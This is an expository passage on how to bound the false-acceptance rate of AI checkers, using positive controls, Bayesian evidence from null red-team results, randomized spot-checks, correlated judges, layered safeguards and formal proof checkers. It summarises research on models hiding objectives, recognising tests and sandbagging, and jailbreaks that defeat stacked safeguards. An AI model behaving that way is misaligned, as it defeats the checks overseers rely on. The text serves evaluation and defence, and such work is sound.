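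A checker or model with a known flaw is a positive control. The term comes from laboratory science, where researchers include a sample that should test positive to make sure the test works. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes using a positive control to test teams of human auditors. The researchers trained a chatbot to exploit biases in reward models (the automatic graders that developers use in training) and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then examined the chatbot without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the chatbot's weights and training data identified the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the chatbot, did not.

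The overall success rate of three in four is a very rough estimate, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 19% to 99%. It also combines teams with two kinds of access. Most attackers of a commercial checker would have only the fourth team's access, and one failed attempt is little evidence of how often they would succeed. The experiment shows that people can find an unfamiliar hidden flaw when they have enough access, so a null result from a similar audit would be some evidence that no such flaw exists.

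### How much a null result is worth

Kaur's framework turns the results of positive controls into a measure of evidence. Suppose a checker is either unsafe or acceptable, under some definition of the two. Let q₁ be the probability that a search finds a failure if the checker is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it finds one if the checker is acceptable. An acceptable checker needn't be perfect, so q₀ can be well above zero. If n independent searches all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

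[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The new odds that the checker was unsafe are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the checker is safe. If the checker had a 50% chance of being unsafe before the search, it has a 10% chance after the null result.

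With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, the ratio for one search is 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds. Five null results give (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13, which is 2.92 bits. The five searches provide less evidence than one search in the first example, although each is just as likely to succeed against an unsafe checker. A failed search can therefore be weak evidence even when the attack success rate is high.

| Search | Independent trials | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence from finding nothing |
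|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 520 prompts | 1% | 0.5% | 3.78 bits |
| Fixed prompts | 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits |
| Adaptive | 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| Adaptive | 5 campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 bits |
| Adaptive | 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits |

Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them. They show that fixed prompts can be very informative when an unsafe checker fails fairly often. When failures are ten times rarer, the same prompts provide about a tenth as much evidence, and it would take about 4,400 of them to match one good campaign.

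In the formula, the value of a campaign depends on the ratio between the two chances of finding nothing, whereas Kaur attributes it to the gap between q₁ and q₀. A team with q₁ = 0.99 and q₀ = 0.9 provides 3.32 bits, slightly more than in the first example, even though the gap is only nine percentage points. This team almost never fails against an unsafe checker, so a failure is strong evidence that the checker is safe.

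The value of a null result is thus very sensitive to q₁ when q₁ is high, and a team can't estimate q₁ precisely from a few positive controls. If the team finds the flaw in nine controls out of ten, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 56% to 99.7%. With q₀ at 0.1, the team's next null result could be worth from about 1 bit to 8.5 bits.

Kaur considers q₀ even harder to estimate, because estimating it requires running the search on checkers known to be acceptable. Testers who can't do this can use an upper bound on q₀ in the formula, which gives a lower bound on the evidence. They can also reduce q₀ by defining success more strictly, for example by counting only universal jailbreaks.

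### One campaign, one trial

Like a training run, an expert's adaptive campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages. The rates q₁ and q₀ are the chances that a whole campaign succeeds, so they can't be applied to each message. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, doing so would wrongly credit one campaign with 317 bits of evidence, enough to divide the odds by about 10⁹⁵.

Kaur says that to get a second trial, the tester must restart the procedure with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first campaign. Even then, the two campaigns may not be independent. If five teams think so much alike that they always succeed or fail together, five null results provide 3.17 bits, the same as one, instead of 15.85. The number of independent campaigns therefore depends on how differently the teams search, which also determines whether capture-recapture works.

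### Are planted flaws too easy?

A positive control gives the right q₁ only if real flaws are as hard to find as the planted one. A planted flaw may be easier to find, because it has to be one that somebody could think of. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in software vulnerability research, warns that scores on injected or reproduced vulnerabilities don't establish what a system can achieve on real software. Walia and Carver (2008) raised a similar concern about software inspection in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*. They noted that earlier tests of capture-recapture had used documents with a known number of defects, and argued that the method also needed testing on naturally occurring defects.

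The effect on a null result can be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a checker is acceptable, a 25% chance that it has a flaw as easy to find as the planted one, and a 25% chance that it has an obscure flaw. A campaign finds the easy flaw 90% of the time and the obscure flaw 20% of the time, and it reports a failure in an acceptable checker 10% of the time. After one null result, the probabilities are in proportion to

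- 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45 for an acceptable checker;
- 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for an easy flaw;
- 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for an obscure flaw.

The checker is still unsafe with probability 0.225/0.675, or 33%. A tester who assumed that every flaw was as easy to find as the planted one would have estimated 10%. After five independent null results, the true probability is 22%, but the tester's estimate would be below 0.002%. More campaigns of the same kind almost completely rule out the easy flaw but leave most of the uncertainty about the obscure one.

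Some evidence suggests that natural flaws can be very hard to find. *SoK* cites an estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) each year. Rajan's tests of scientific graders accidentally included a small natural control, because four of the graders that the AI agent failed to fool had real flaws. The agent found none of the four flaws, so its failures against the other graders are weak evidence that those graders were sound.

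Natural flaws can also serve as deliberate controls. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a method in which one team finds vulnerabilities and leaves them unfixed, to see whether a second team finds them too. Testers of an AI checker could similarly give a new team an old version whose flaws have since been found, provided nobody on the team has heard of them. This should be more realistic than planting flaws, but it is still likely to overestimate q₁, because the test uses only flaws that somebody has already found, and testers worry most about the ones nobody has found.

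Several controls of varying difficulty would measure thoroughness better than a single one. If a team finds the flaws that took earlier experts an hour to find but misses those that took a week, its null result is weak evidence that the checker has no flaws of the harder kind.

The share of flaws a search finds also depends on how many the control contains. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the known vulnerabilities in C files with one each but only 39% in files with nine, because models tend to stop after finding a few. A tester who used the 91% figure to estimate how many flaws remain in a file with many would get far too low a number. This matters less when a search finds nothing, since a model that finds 39% of nine vulnerabilities will usually find at least one.

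### Models that recognise a test

A checker that contains a language model might behave differently when it detects a test, for example by being stricter with an obviously artificial attack than with the same attack in ordinary traffic. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If the planted flaw appears under test conditions but the real one doesn't, the control will overstate q₁ and make the null result look more informative than it is.

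If a checker can recognise tests, finding no failures can, in the worst case, be evidence that it is unsafe. Suppose an acceptable checker fails in 10% of test campaigns, while an unsafe one recognises the tests and fails in only 5%. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable for a campaign with no failures is then 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so each such campaign slightly raises the probability that the checker is unsafe.

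Using several kinds of test may not help if the model responds to every test it recognises with the same strategy, because all the results then depend on that strategy. Kaur shows that no number of such tests can provide more evidence about the model than the strategy itself does. Testing the positive control under the same conditions doesn't remove the problem unless the control is as good at recognising tests as the real checker.

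Testers can make it harder for the checker to detect a test by mixing attacks into ordinary traffic at a realistic rate and giving them no distinctive format. They can also measure the effect of detection by submitting the same attacks in an obvious test and in realistic traffic, then comparing the false acceptance rates. If the rate is higher in realistic traffic, the null results from the obvious test deserve less weight. If the rates match, the checker may have detected a test in both settings or in neither.

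## Bounds that hold for every attacker

All the tests described so far need an assumption about untested attackers to put an upper limit on the soundness error. For some tasks, the checker can avoid this assumption by choosing at random what to inspect after the attacker has submitted an item. The attacker may know exactly how the checker works but can't predict the choice. Rabin's bound for the Miller-Rabin test comes from this kind of randomness, and the same idea works for some claims that AI models make.

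### Checking a conference schedule

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this kind of bound with a conference schedule, although their tests on GPQA Diamond did not give one. A language model proposes the schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Every session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and overlapping sessions can't share a speaker or room. Before questioning the model, the organiser turns these rules into a list of J requirements. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

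If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement on the list fails. The organiser draws a failing requirement with probability at least 1/J, and the check then fails regardless of the model's output, because the conflict is in the records. A false claim therefore passes each round with probability at most 1 − 1/J. This bound holds for every prover, including one with unlimited computing power that adapts to earlier rounds.

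With J = 20, a false claim passes n checks with probability at most 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. This assumes the organiser never makes a mistake. If the organiser instead carries out each check correctly at least 90% of the time, each check catches a false claim with probability at least 0.9/20, or 4.5%, and it takes 66 passed checks to get below 5%.

| Requirements | Checks carried out correctly | Rounds that use a random draw | Passed checks needed for a 5% target |
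|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | All | 59 |
| 20 | 90% | All | 66 |
| 100 | 90% | All | 332 |
| 100 | 90% | One in five, on average | 1,663 |

In the last row, the organiser spends most rounds on questions that arise from the conversation. These may find conflicts better than random draws do, but a deceptive model can steer the conversation away from them. Only the random draws count towards the bound.

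The numbers are large because a schedule may have only one conflict, which a random check will probably miss. An organiser with time for 59 checks would do better to check all 20 requirements, which will reveal any conflict if every check is correct. Even if each check is only 90% reliable, going through the list twice takes 40 checks and leaves at most a 1% chance that a given conflict goes undetected. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail a large share of them.

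### The running evidence value

Multiplying the probabilities is enough if the organiser fixes the number of rounds in advance. But the organiser may want to ask follow-up questions and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Zhang and colleagues' soundness theorem allows for this with a running evidence value, M.

Let q be the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, which is 1 − 1/J for the schedule. Let c be the lowest probability that the human executes a check correctly. To catch a false claim, the human must execute the check correctly and the check must expose the error, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most

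r = 1 − c(1 − q).

M starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/r. A failed check sets it to 0 and ends the review with a rejection. The human accepts the claim when M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the target for false acceptance. With r = 0.95 and δ = 5%, the threshold is 20. M is 19.6 after 58 passed checks and 20.6 after 59, so the human accepts after the 59th.

The proof that a false claim reaches the threshold with probability at most δ has four steps:

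1. Suppose that the claim is false and the review has reached some round. Whatever has happened so far, the next check passes with probability at most r.
2. M becomes M/r if the check passes and 0 if it fails. Its expected value after the round is therefore at most r × M/r, which is M.
3. Follow-up questions that don't count as evidence leave M unchanged. So M never rises on average, and since it starts at 1, its expected value when the review stops is at most 1.
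4. Let P be the probability that M ever reaches 1/δ, and suppose that the review stops if it does. M is never negative, so its expected value at the end is at least P/δ. By step 3, P/δ is at most 1, so P is at most δ.

The last step is an instance of Ville's inequality. For example, someone who enters a casino with £1 and can only make fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, whatever system they use.

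The proof doesn't require the rounds to be independent, and r can vary from round to round if the human fixes it before each one. But r must hold after every possible history, which is a demanding condition on c. The model can't influence the draw, but it can present accurate entries confusingly, so c must cover the most confusing presentation the model could devise. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate doesn't establish this. The random draw removes the need for assumptions about how the model chooses its false claim, but not the need to measure how reliable the human is under deception. Testing people against a deceptive model would give only an estimate of c, with the same difficulties as estimating soundness.

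A second theorem covers true claims. If the model answers adequately with probability at least a in each round, the human accepts a true claim after n rounds with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. If the model always answers adequately and c is 90%, the guarantee over 66 rounds is 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.1%. The actual rate could be higher, because a mistaken comparison sometimes results in a pass. In the example with 20 requirements, c would have to be above 99.8% to guarantee that true claims are accepted 90% of the time.

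### Checks that catch errors more often

Freivalds' check, from 1977, catches any false claim about a matrix product with probability at least 1/2. Suppose a model claims that AB = C, where A, B and C are d × d matrices and all arithmetic is modulo a prime. The verifier picks a random column vector t of 0s and 1s and checks whether A(Bt) = Ct, which takes three matrix-vector multiplications.

If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry in some row j and column k. Entry j of Dt is this number times the kth entry of t, plus a sum that doesn't involve the kth entry. Changing the kth entry from 0 to 1 changes the total, so at most one of the two values makes the total zero. The check therefore exposes the error with probability at least a half, even if only one entry of C is wrong. Five checks reduce the chance of false acceptance to at most 1/32, or about 3%, whatever the size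 of the matrices.

For 20 × 20 matrices, five checks take 11,700 additions and multiplications, compared with 15,600 for multiplying A and B directly. The saving grows with the size of the matrices. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, five checks take about a 67th of the work.

Zhang and colleagues also compare the two methods for a person with a fixed amount of effort. Direct multiplication is exact, but under their assumptions the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so the bound on false acceptance is 6.2%. Five Freivalds checks lower the bound to 3.3% and still accept at least 91% of correct products. If the targets are at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% acceptance of correct products, four checks would miss the first and six would no longer guarantee the second. But nobody has measured these human error rates, and if direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed,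 it would meet both targets too.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) develops a randomised check for data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced a model. A company might use these estimates to decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data. The more accurate methods retrain the model on many random subsets of the data. In one study, researchers trained three million small networks, far more than a data supplier could train to repeat the work.

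A contributor could retrain the model a few times and test how well the company's scores predict the results. If the company had halved every score to halve its payments, the predictions would be worse, but the contributor wouldn't know how good they should have been. Karchmer and colleagues' protocol also estimates how accurate the best possible scores would be, without computing those scores. The contributor delegates part of this work to the company and spot-checks it. Except with a small probability chosen in advance, the contributor either gets scores whose error is within ε of the best possible or aborts. This holds even if the company has infinite computing power. The number of retrainings the contributor needs grows in proportion to 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

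### When asking again does not help

Repeating Freivalds' check works because every wrong matrix has at least an even chance of failing each time. A language model may not have this property. If it always accepts the same half of all bad proofs, that half will get through no matter how many acceptances in a row are required. Gupta and Joshi call errors systematic when they depend on a property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword.

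Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, measured how little repetition can achieve against errors of this kind. The experiment concerned workflows that chain model calls, searches and other tools, where an untrusted computer may have run one of the steps. That computer must commit to its output, and anyone who doubts it can rerun the step several times and measure how far the original is in meaning from each new version. The output passes if the median distance is at most 0.608, a threshold Alimoğlu chose to separate honest reruns from answers to other questions.

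The table shows how many outputs passed. The variable threshold in the last column is the average distance between the five reruns, plus one standard deviation.

| Output submitted | Typical distance from the reruns | Passed with one rerun | Passed with five reruns | Passed with five reruns and a variable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.088 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
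| Answer to a different question | 0.967 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| False answer to the right question | 0.240 | 26 of 29 | 27 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| False answer aimed at the fixed threshold | 0.181 | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| False answer aimed at the variable threshold | 0.255 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Confident false answers to the right question passed in 26 of 29 trials with one rerun and 27 of 29 with five. They were typically 0.24 from the honest answers, well within the threshold. More reruns make the estimate of this distance more precise but don't increase the distance itself. One false answer swapped the order and dates of two Civil War battles and was only 0.115 from an honest one, because the distance depends mainly on what a text is about.

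The variable threshold did much better, largely because it was stricter. The best fixed threshold that still accepted every honest answer would have let through 20 of the 29 false answers, while the variable threshold let through 10. The attacker also has to guess at the variable threshold, because it depends on reruns done after the attacker commits to an answer. This uncertainty mattered in only three of the 11 cases where the variable threshold caught an attacker who was targeting it. In the other eight, the false answer would have failed even if the attacker had known the exact threshold. The variable threshold has no proved bound like the one for Freivalds' check, so a better attacker might beat it more often. It also needs enough reruns, since with only three it rejected three of the 15 honest answers.

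### Several checkers at once

A developer can also require two different checkers to accept an item. If they accept bad items from the same source at rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept a bad item is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each checker accepts 10% of bad items, both accept 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1.

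Randomised checks with proved bounds avoid this problem. Each bound holds for every individual bad item, so if two checks make independent random draws, the chance that both accept a given bad item is at most the product of their bounds. Language models have no such bounds, so ρ has to be measured.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often nine language models from seven model families were wrong on the same items. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on about one item in 25,000, but they were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000.

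The average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes,

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

where k is the number of judges. The denominator is the design effect that survey statisticians use for clustered samples. However many judges join the panel, the effective number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, if the average correlation stays the same.

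The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. People often disagree about items like these, so the correlation could be different for tasks like proof checking, but Kohli found almost the same effective number when judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

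The effective number can't be used to calculate the chance that every judge is wrong. Two independent judges with a typical error rate of 32% would both be wrong on about 10% of items, and all nine judges in the experiment were wrong together at half that rate. Requiring unanimity therefore gave more protection than two independent votes would, although the nine judges still failed together more than a thousand times as often as nine independent judges would have. An attacker would look for the items that fool all nine.

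The same question arises for chatbots, whose developers often stack several safeguards and assume that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this assumption with seven safeguards, including a model trained to recognise harmful requests, a filter for unnatural text and two detectors that read the chatbot's internal activations. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, tailoring the prompts to it.

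Some requests are easier to get answered than others, which makes any two safeguards appear to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also ran the same attack twice on a chatbot with no safeguards. The successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a detectably higher correlation. The safeguards didn't fail independently, but we can't tell from the data whether they share weaknesses or only faced the same easy and hard requests.

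These correlations can't go directly into the formula for joint failure, because it requires both safeguards to receive the same prompt and Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker wrote a different prompt for each. Even correlations measured on identical prompts wouldn't predict the result of an attack on the whole stack, because one safeguard may alter the prompt before the next one receives it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the whole stack, the success rate was higher than the estimate from separate safeguards in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests in one test, compared with an estimate of 60%.

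The model trained to recognise harmful requests provided most of the protection, cutting the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3%. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, used a thirtieth of the search budget and succeeded against this safeguard 19% of the time.

### What a formal proof checker guarantees

Formal proof checkers can offer guarantees against every attacker without using randomness. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If the kernel has no bugs and accepts a proof, that proof establishes the formal statement, even if its author was trying to deceive. But somebody has to translate the original question into a formal statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is right.

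*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. Including modified copies, the audit covered 13 versions with about 10,000 problems. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, but some are false alarms and different versions repeat the same problems, so this isn't a count of wrong statements. For 398 of the warnings, the defect was mechanically certified, for example by a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

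Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without causing an error. Other defects are mistakes in translation. One statement covered an inequality but left out the second half of the original question, which was to find when the two sides are equal. Another included an assumption that can never be true. Anything follows from such an assumption, so a prover could finish the proof without doing any of the intended mathematics.

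For someone who wants the original question answered, these last two defects cause systematic false acceptances, because the kernel will accept the same irrelevant proof every time. If a defect instead makes a true theorem false, no correct solution can pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that defects can raise or lower an AI prover's score.

The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug, fixed in version 4.20.0, let one Lean command report success without the kernel properly checking the proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, depended on this bug. Another command makes Lean rely on its entire compiler, not just the kernel, and known compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of false statements. A stricter evaluation program now disallows this command.

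The translation is a greater risk when an AI model writes it. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them, yet only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. The threat model should therefore specify who writes the formal statement. If the attacker does, a person has to read it carefully, although this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

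### Soundness that depends on a hard problem

The conference organiser's check works because the records can't change after the draw. If the records are too long for the organiser to store and the company that runs the model keeps them instead, the company could wait for each question and then alter the relevant record. To prevent this, the organiser can ask in advance for a digest of the records, which is a short string calculated from the data, for example with SHA-256. Any change to the records will almost certainly change the digest.

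There are far more possible sets of records than digests, so different records with the same digest must exist. A company with unlimited computing power could find such records and use them to cheat, but nobody knows a feasible way to do this for SHA-256. The check is computationally sound, meaning its bound holds for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power. As Zhang and colleagues explain, theorists call such a protocol an interactive argument and reserve "interactive proof" for protocols that are sound even against unlimited provers. The soundness error ε(b) of an argument is small for any realistic budget b but may approach 1 for an unlimited one.

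To prove computational soundness, cryptographers usually show that any attacker who could fool the checker too often could also solve a problem they believe is hard, such as finding two inputs with the same digest. Such a proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided the problem is hard. Alimoğlu's protocol needs such an assumption because it relies on digests and on digital signatures that nobody can forge. Even Freivalds' check usually needs one in practice, since most computers generate "random" numbers with an algorithm, and an attacker who could predict the numbers could prepare a wrong answer that passes.

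Nobody has proved that the problems behind modern cryptography are hard. Confidence that they are rests partly on years of failed attacks. This is stronger evidence than most null results, because the targets are public and many skilled people have had strong reasons to attack them. But the evidence may not apply to a new kind of attacker.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that new attackers had overturned some of these judgements. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had separately discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that help secure the internet. The flaws are mathematical and, according to the statement, "have always existed". The discoveries therefore changed the evidence for these systems' soundness but not their true soundness. Decades of failure by human cryptographers had shown that the weaknesses were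 hard for people to find with the tools they had, but had shown much less about what an AI model could find.

The companies also say in their statement that the finding is not an immediate threat to the public and doesn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. They don't name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say how much easier an attack has become. A weakness can be serious in theory and still leave a system secure for now. For example, an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ is about 270 million times faster but still needs far more computation than any real attacker could carry out. The companies also don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, so outsiders can't use the overlap to estimate how many remain.

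The post-quantum standards also rely on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. It is reassuring that these particular weaknesses don't affect them, but they could have others. Anthropic describes the general principle as "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and people have had less time to try to break the newer standards.

Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The US National Security Agency had called for a faster move three days before the statement. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and that being able to replace an algorithm quickly now matters more than confidence in any single algorithm. Being able to do so also makes sense for an AI checker that relies on digests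 or signatures, since its bound could fail even if the checker itself doesn't change.

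## When an estimate supports a deployment claim

Most AI checkers have no proved bound, so a developer who wants to release one has to argue from test results. The argument needs at least five premises:

1. The search found at most k false acceptances.
2. The search was strong enough to find the flaws that matter.
3. Real attackers will not exceed its budget or its methods.
4. The deployed system matches the tested one.
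5. The remaining risk is tolerable.

A confidence bound accounts only for chance variation in the count k. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of the bound and 90% sure of each of the other four premises. If the doubts are independent, the developer can be 62% sure that everything holds (0.95 × 0.9⁴). Without assuming independence, the developer can only be sure of at least 55%, because the probability that something fails could be as high as 45% (0.05 + 4 × 0.1).

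| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| At most k false acceptances | Test logs and reference labels | Reviewers miss some false acceptances |
| The search was strong enough | Results on checkers with known flaws, overlap between teams | Real flaws are harder to find than planted ones |
| Attackers will not exceed it | Studies of likely attackers, black-market prices, reports of new attacks | Somebody publishes a better method or releases a stronger model |
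| The deployed system matches | Version records, the same attacks repeated on the live system | The developer changes the model, the prompt, the pass mark or another safeguard |
| The remaining risk is tolerable | Estimates of how many people will attack and what each success would cost | Attacks become more common, or one success enables many more |

### The premises in a worked safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument of this kind for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The system here is a chatbot that could help people cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The case assumes that the chatbot adds to the risk only by helping novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. This assumption makes it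 much easier to argue that the testers were at least as capable as the attackers, but the developer then needs a separate argument about experts.

Each tester's results form a curve showing how many harmful requests the chatbot had answered after a given number of hours. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer instead adds time to a tester's total for each ban the live system would have imposed. A second group of testers measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

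Clymer and colleagues judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable by combining these curves with estimates of how long a novice would need to cause the harm and how long novices are willing to keep trying. Suppose a novice could succeed in 80 hours with an unguarded chatbot, and evading the safeguards takes another 60. Anyone who would give up before 140 hours then fails. The developer compares the resulting risk with the risk if the chatbot didn't exist, and releases the chatbot only if the increase is below a threshold.

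Clymer and colleagues claim that the developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise, and that the risk would stay below the threshold for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. (The month stands in for however long a developer needs.) The second claim is plausible only when attackers need a long time to turn a false acceptance into harm. It could be true of a checker that screens requests for help with a complicated weapon, but not of one that approves payments, because a thief could profit within minutes.

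Showing that the deployed system matches the tested one can also be hard, because one model may reach users by several routes with different safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) therefore recommends a separate judgement for each major configuration. The strength of the search also depends on details that are easy to overlook. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study in which the choice of attack policy could make tests of monitors (systems that watch an AI model for misbehaviour) misleading.

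### How much evidence a release needs

Kaur derives how much evidence is needed from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes. Let L be the loss from releasing an unacceptable checker divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Let O be the odds, before the test, that the checker is unacceptable. After the test, the odds are OΛ, where Λ is the likelihood ratio of the test result.

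Releasing the checker has the lower expected cost if the new odds multiplied by L are at most 1. This gives the condition OΛL ≤ 1, or

Λ ≤ τ = 1/(L × O).

If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds are even before testing, τ is 0.01. The test results must then lower the odds of the "unacceptable" hypothesis by a factor of 100.

Turning τ into a sample size requires defining "acceptable". Kaur assumes that an unacceptable checker has a false acceptance rate of p and an acceptable one has half that rate. If the checker rejects all n independent items, Λ is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. The table shows the n at which Λ falls to τ when L is 100.

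| Unacceptable rate | Acceptable rate | Clean results needed at even odds | Clean results needed at odds of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 | 46,049 |

These figures understate the testing needed, because even an acceptable checker would probably fail such a test. With a false acceptance rate of 0.5%, it has only about a 1% chance of rejecting all 915 items. The developer must therefore plan for some false acceptances. Each one roughly doubles the odds that the checker is unacceptable, and at the 1% rate it takes about 138 more correct rejections to offset it. An acceptable checker makes one false acceptance per 200 items on average, so it would need about 3,000 items to reach the threshold. At the two lower rates, it would need about 30,000 and 300,000.

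The number of clean results needed also depends heavily on the assumed halving. At the 1% rate, 459 would be enough if acceptable checkers never made mistakes, but 4,562 would be needed if their error rate were 0.9%.

L and O are matters of judgement, and a developer has reasons to set both too low. A delay hurts the developer, while much of the harm from a wrongful release may fall on other people. Even odds (O = 1) also look optimistic for a new defence against jailbreaks, since Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve published defences they tried. Raising O to 10 lowers τ to 0.001 and raises the first figure in the table from 915 to 1,372.

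All these sample sizes apply to items drawn at random from a stated source. For deliberate attackers, the unit is a whole campaign. If each campaign had a 90% chance of breaking an unacceptable checker and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one, three failed campaigns would reach τ = 0.01. An acceptable checker would withstand all three 73% of the time, so this test is much more practical, provided somebody can justify the two percentages.

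### Testing for very high reliability

Engineers argued about the same problem decades ago, when software began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Civil aviation required fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

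Littlewood and Strigini asked what a test without failures could establish. Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate λ and that, before the test, every value of λ seems equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over this density gives

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running without a failure for as long as it already has. To be 50% sure of another 10⁹ hours without a failure, a tester would first need to observe 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

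Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a prior. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each repair improves reliability less than the one before. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate.

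A good development process provides only a little evidence. If nobody knows in advance how often a process succeeds, and it has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After three good releases, the fourth would have an expected 80% chance of success. Combining this record with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement falls far short of what aviation required.

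In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per use. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and they did not mean that software reliability can never be measured. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that it can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

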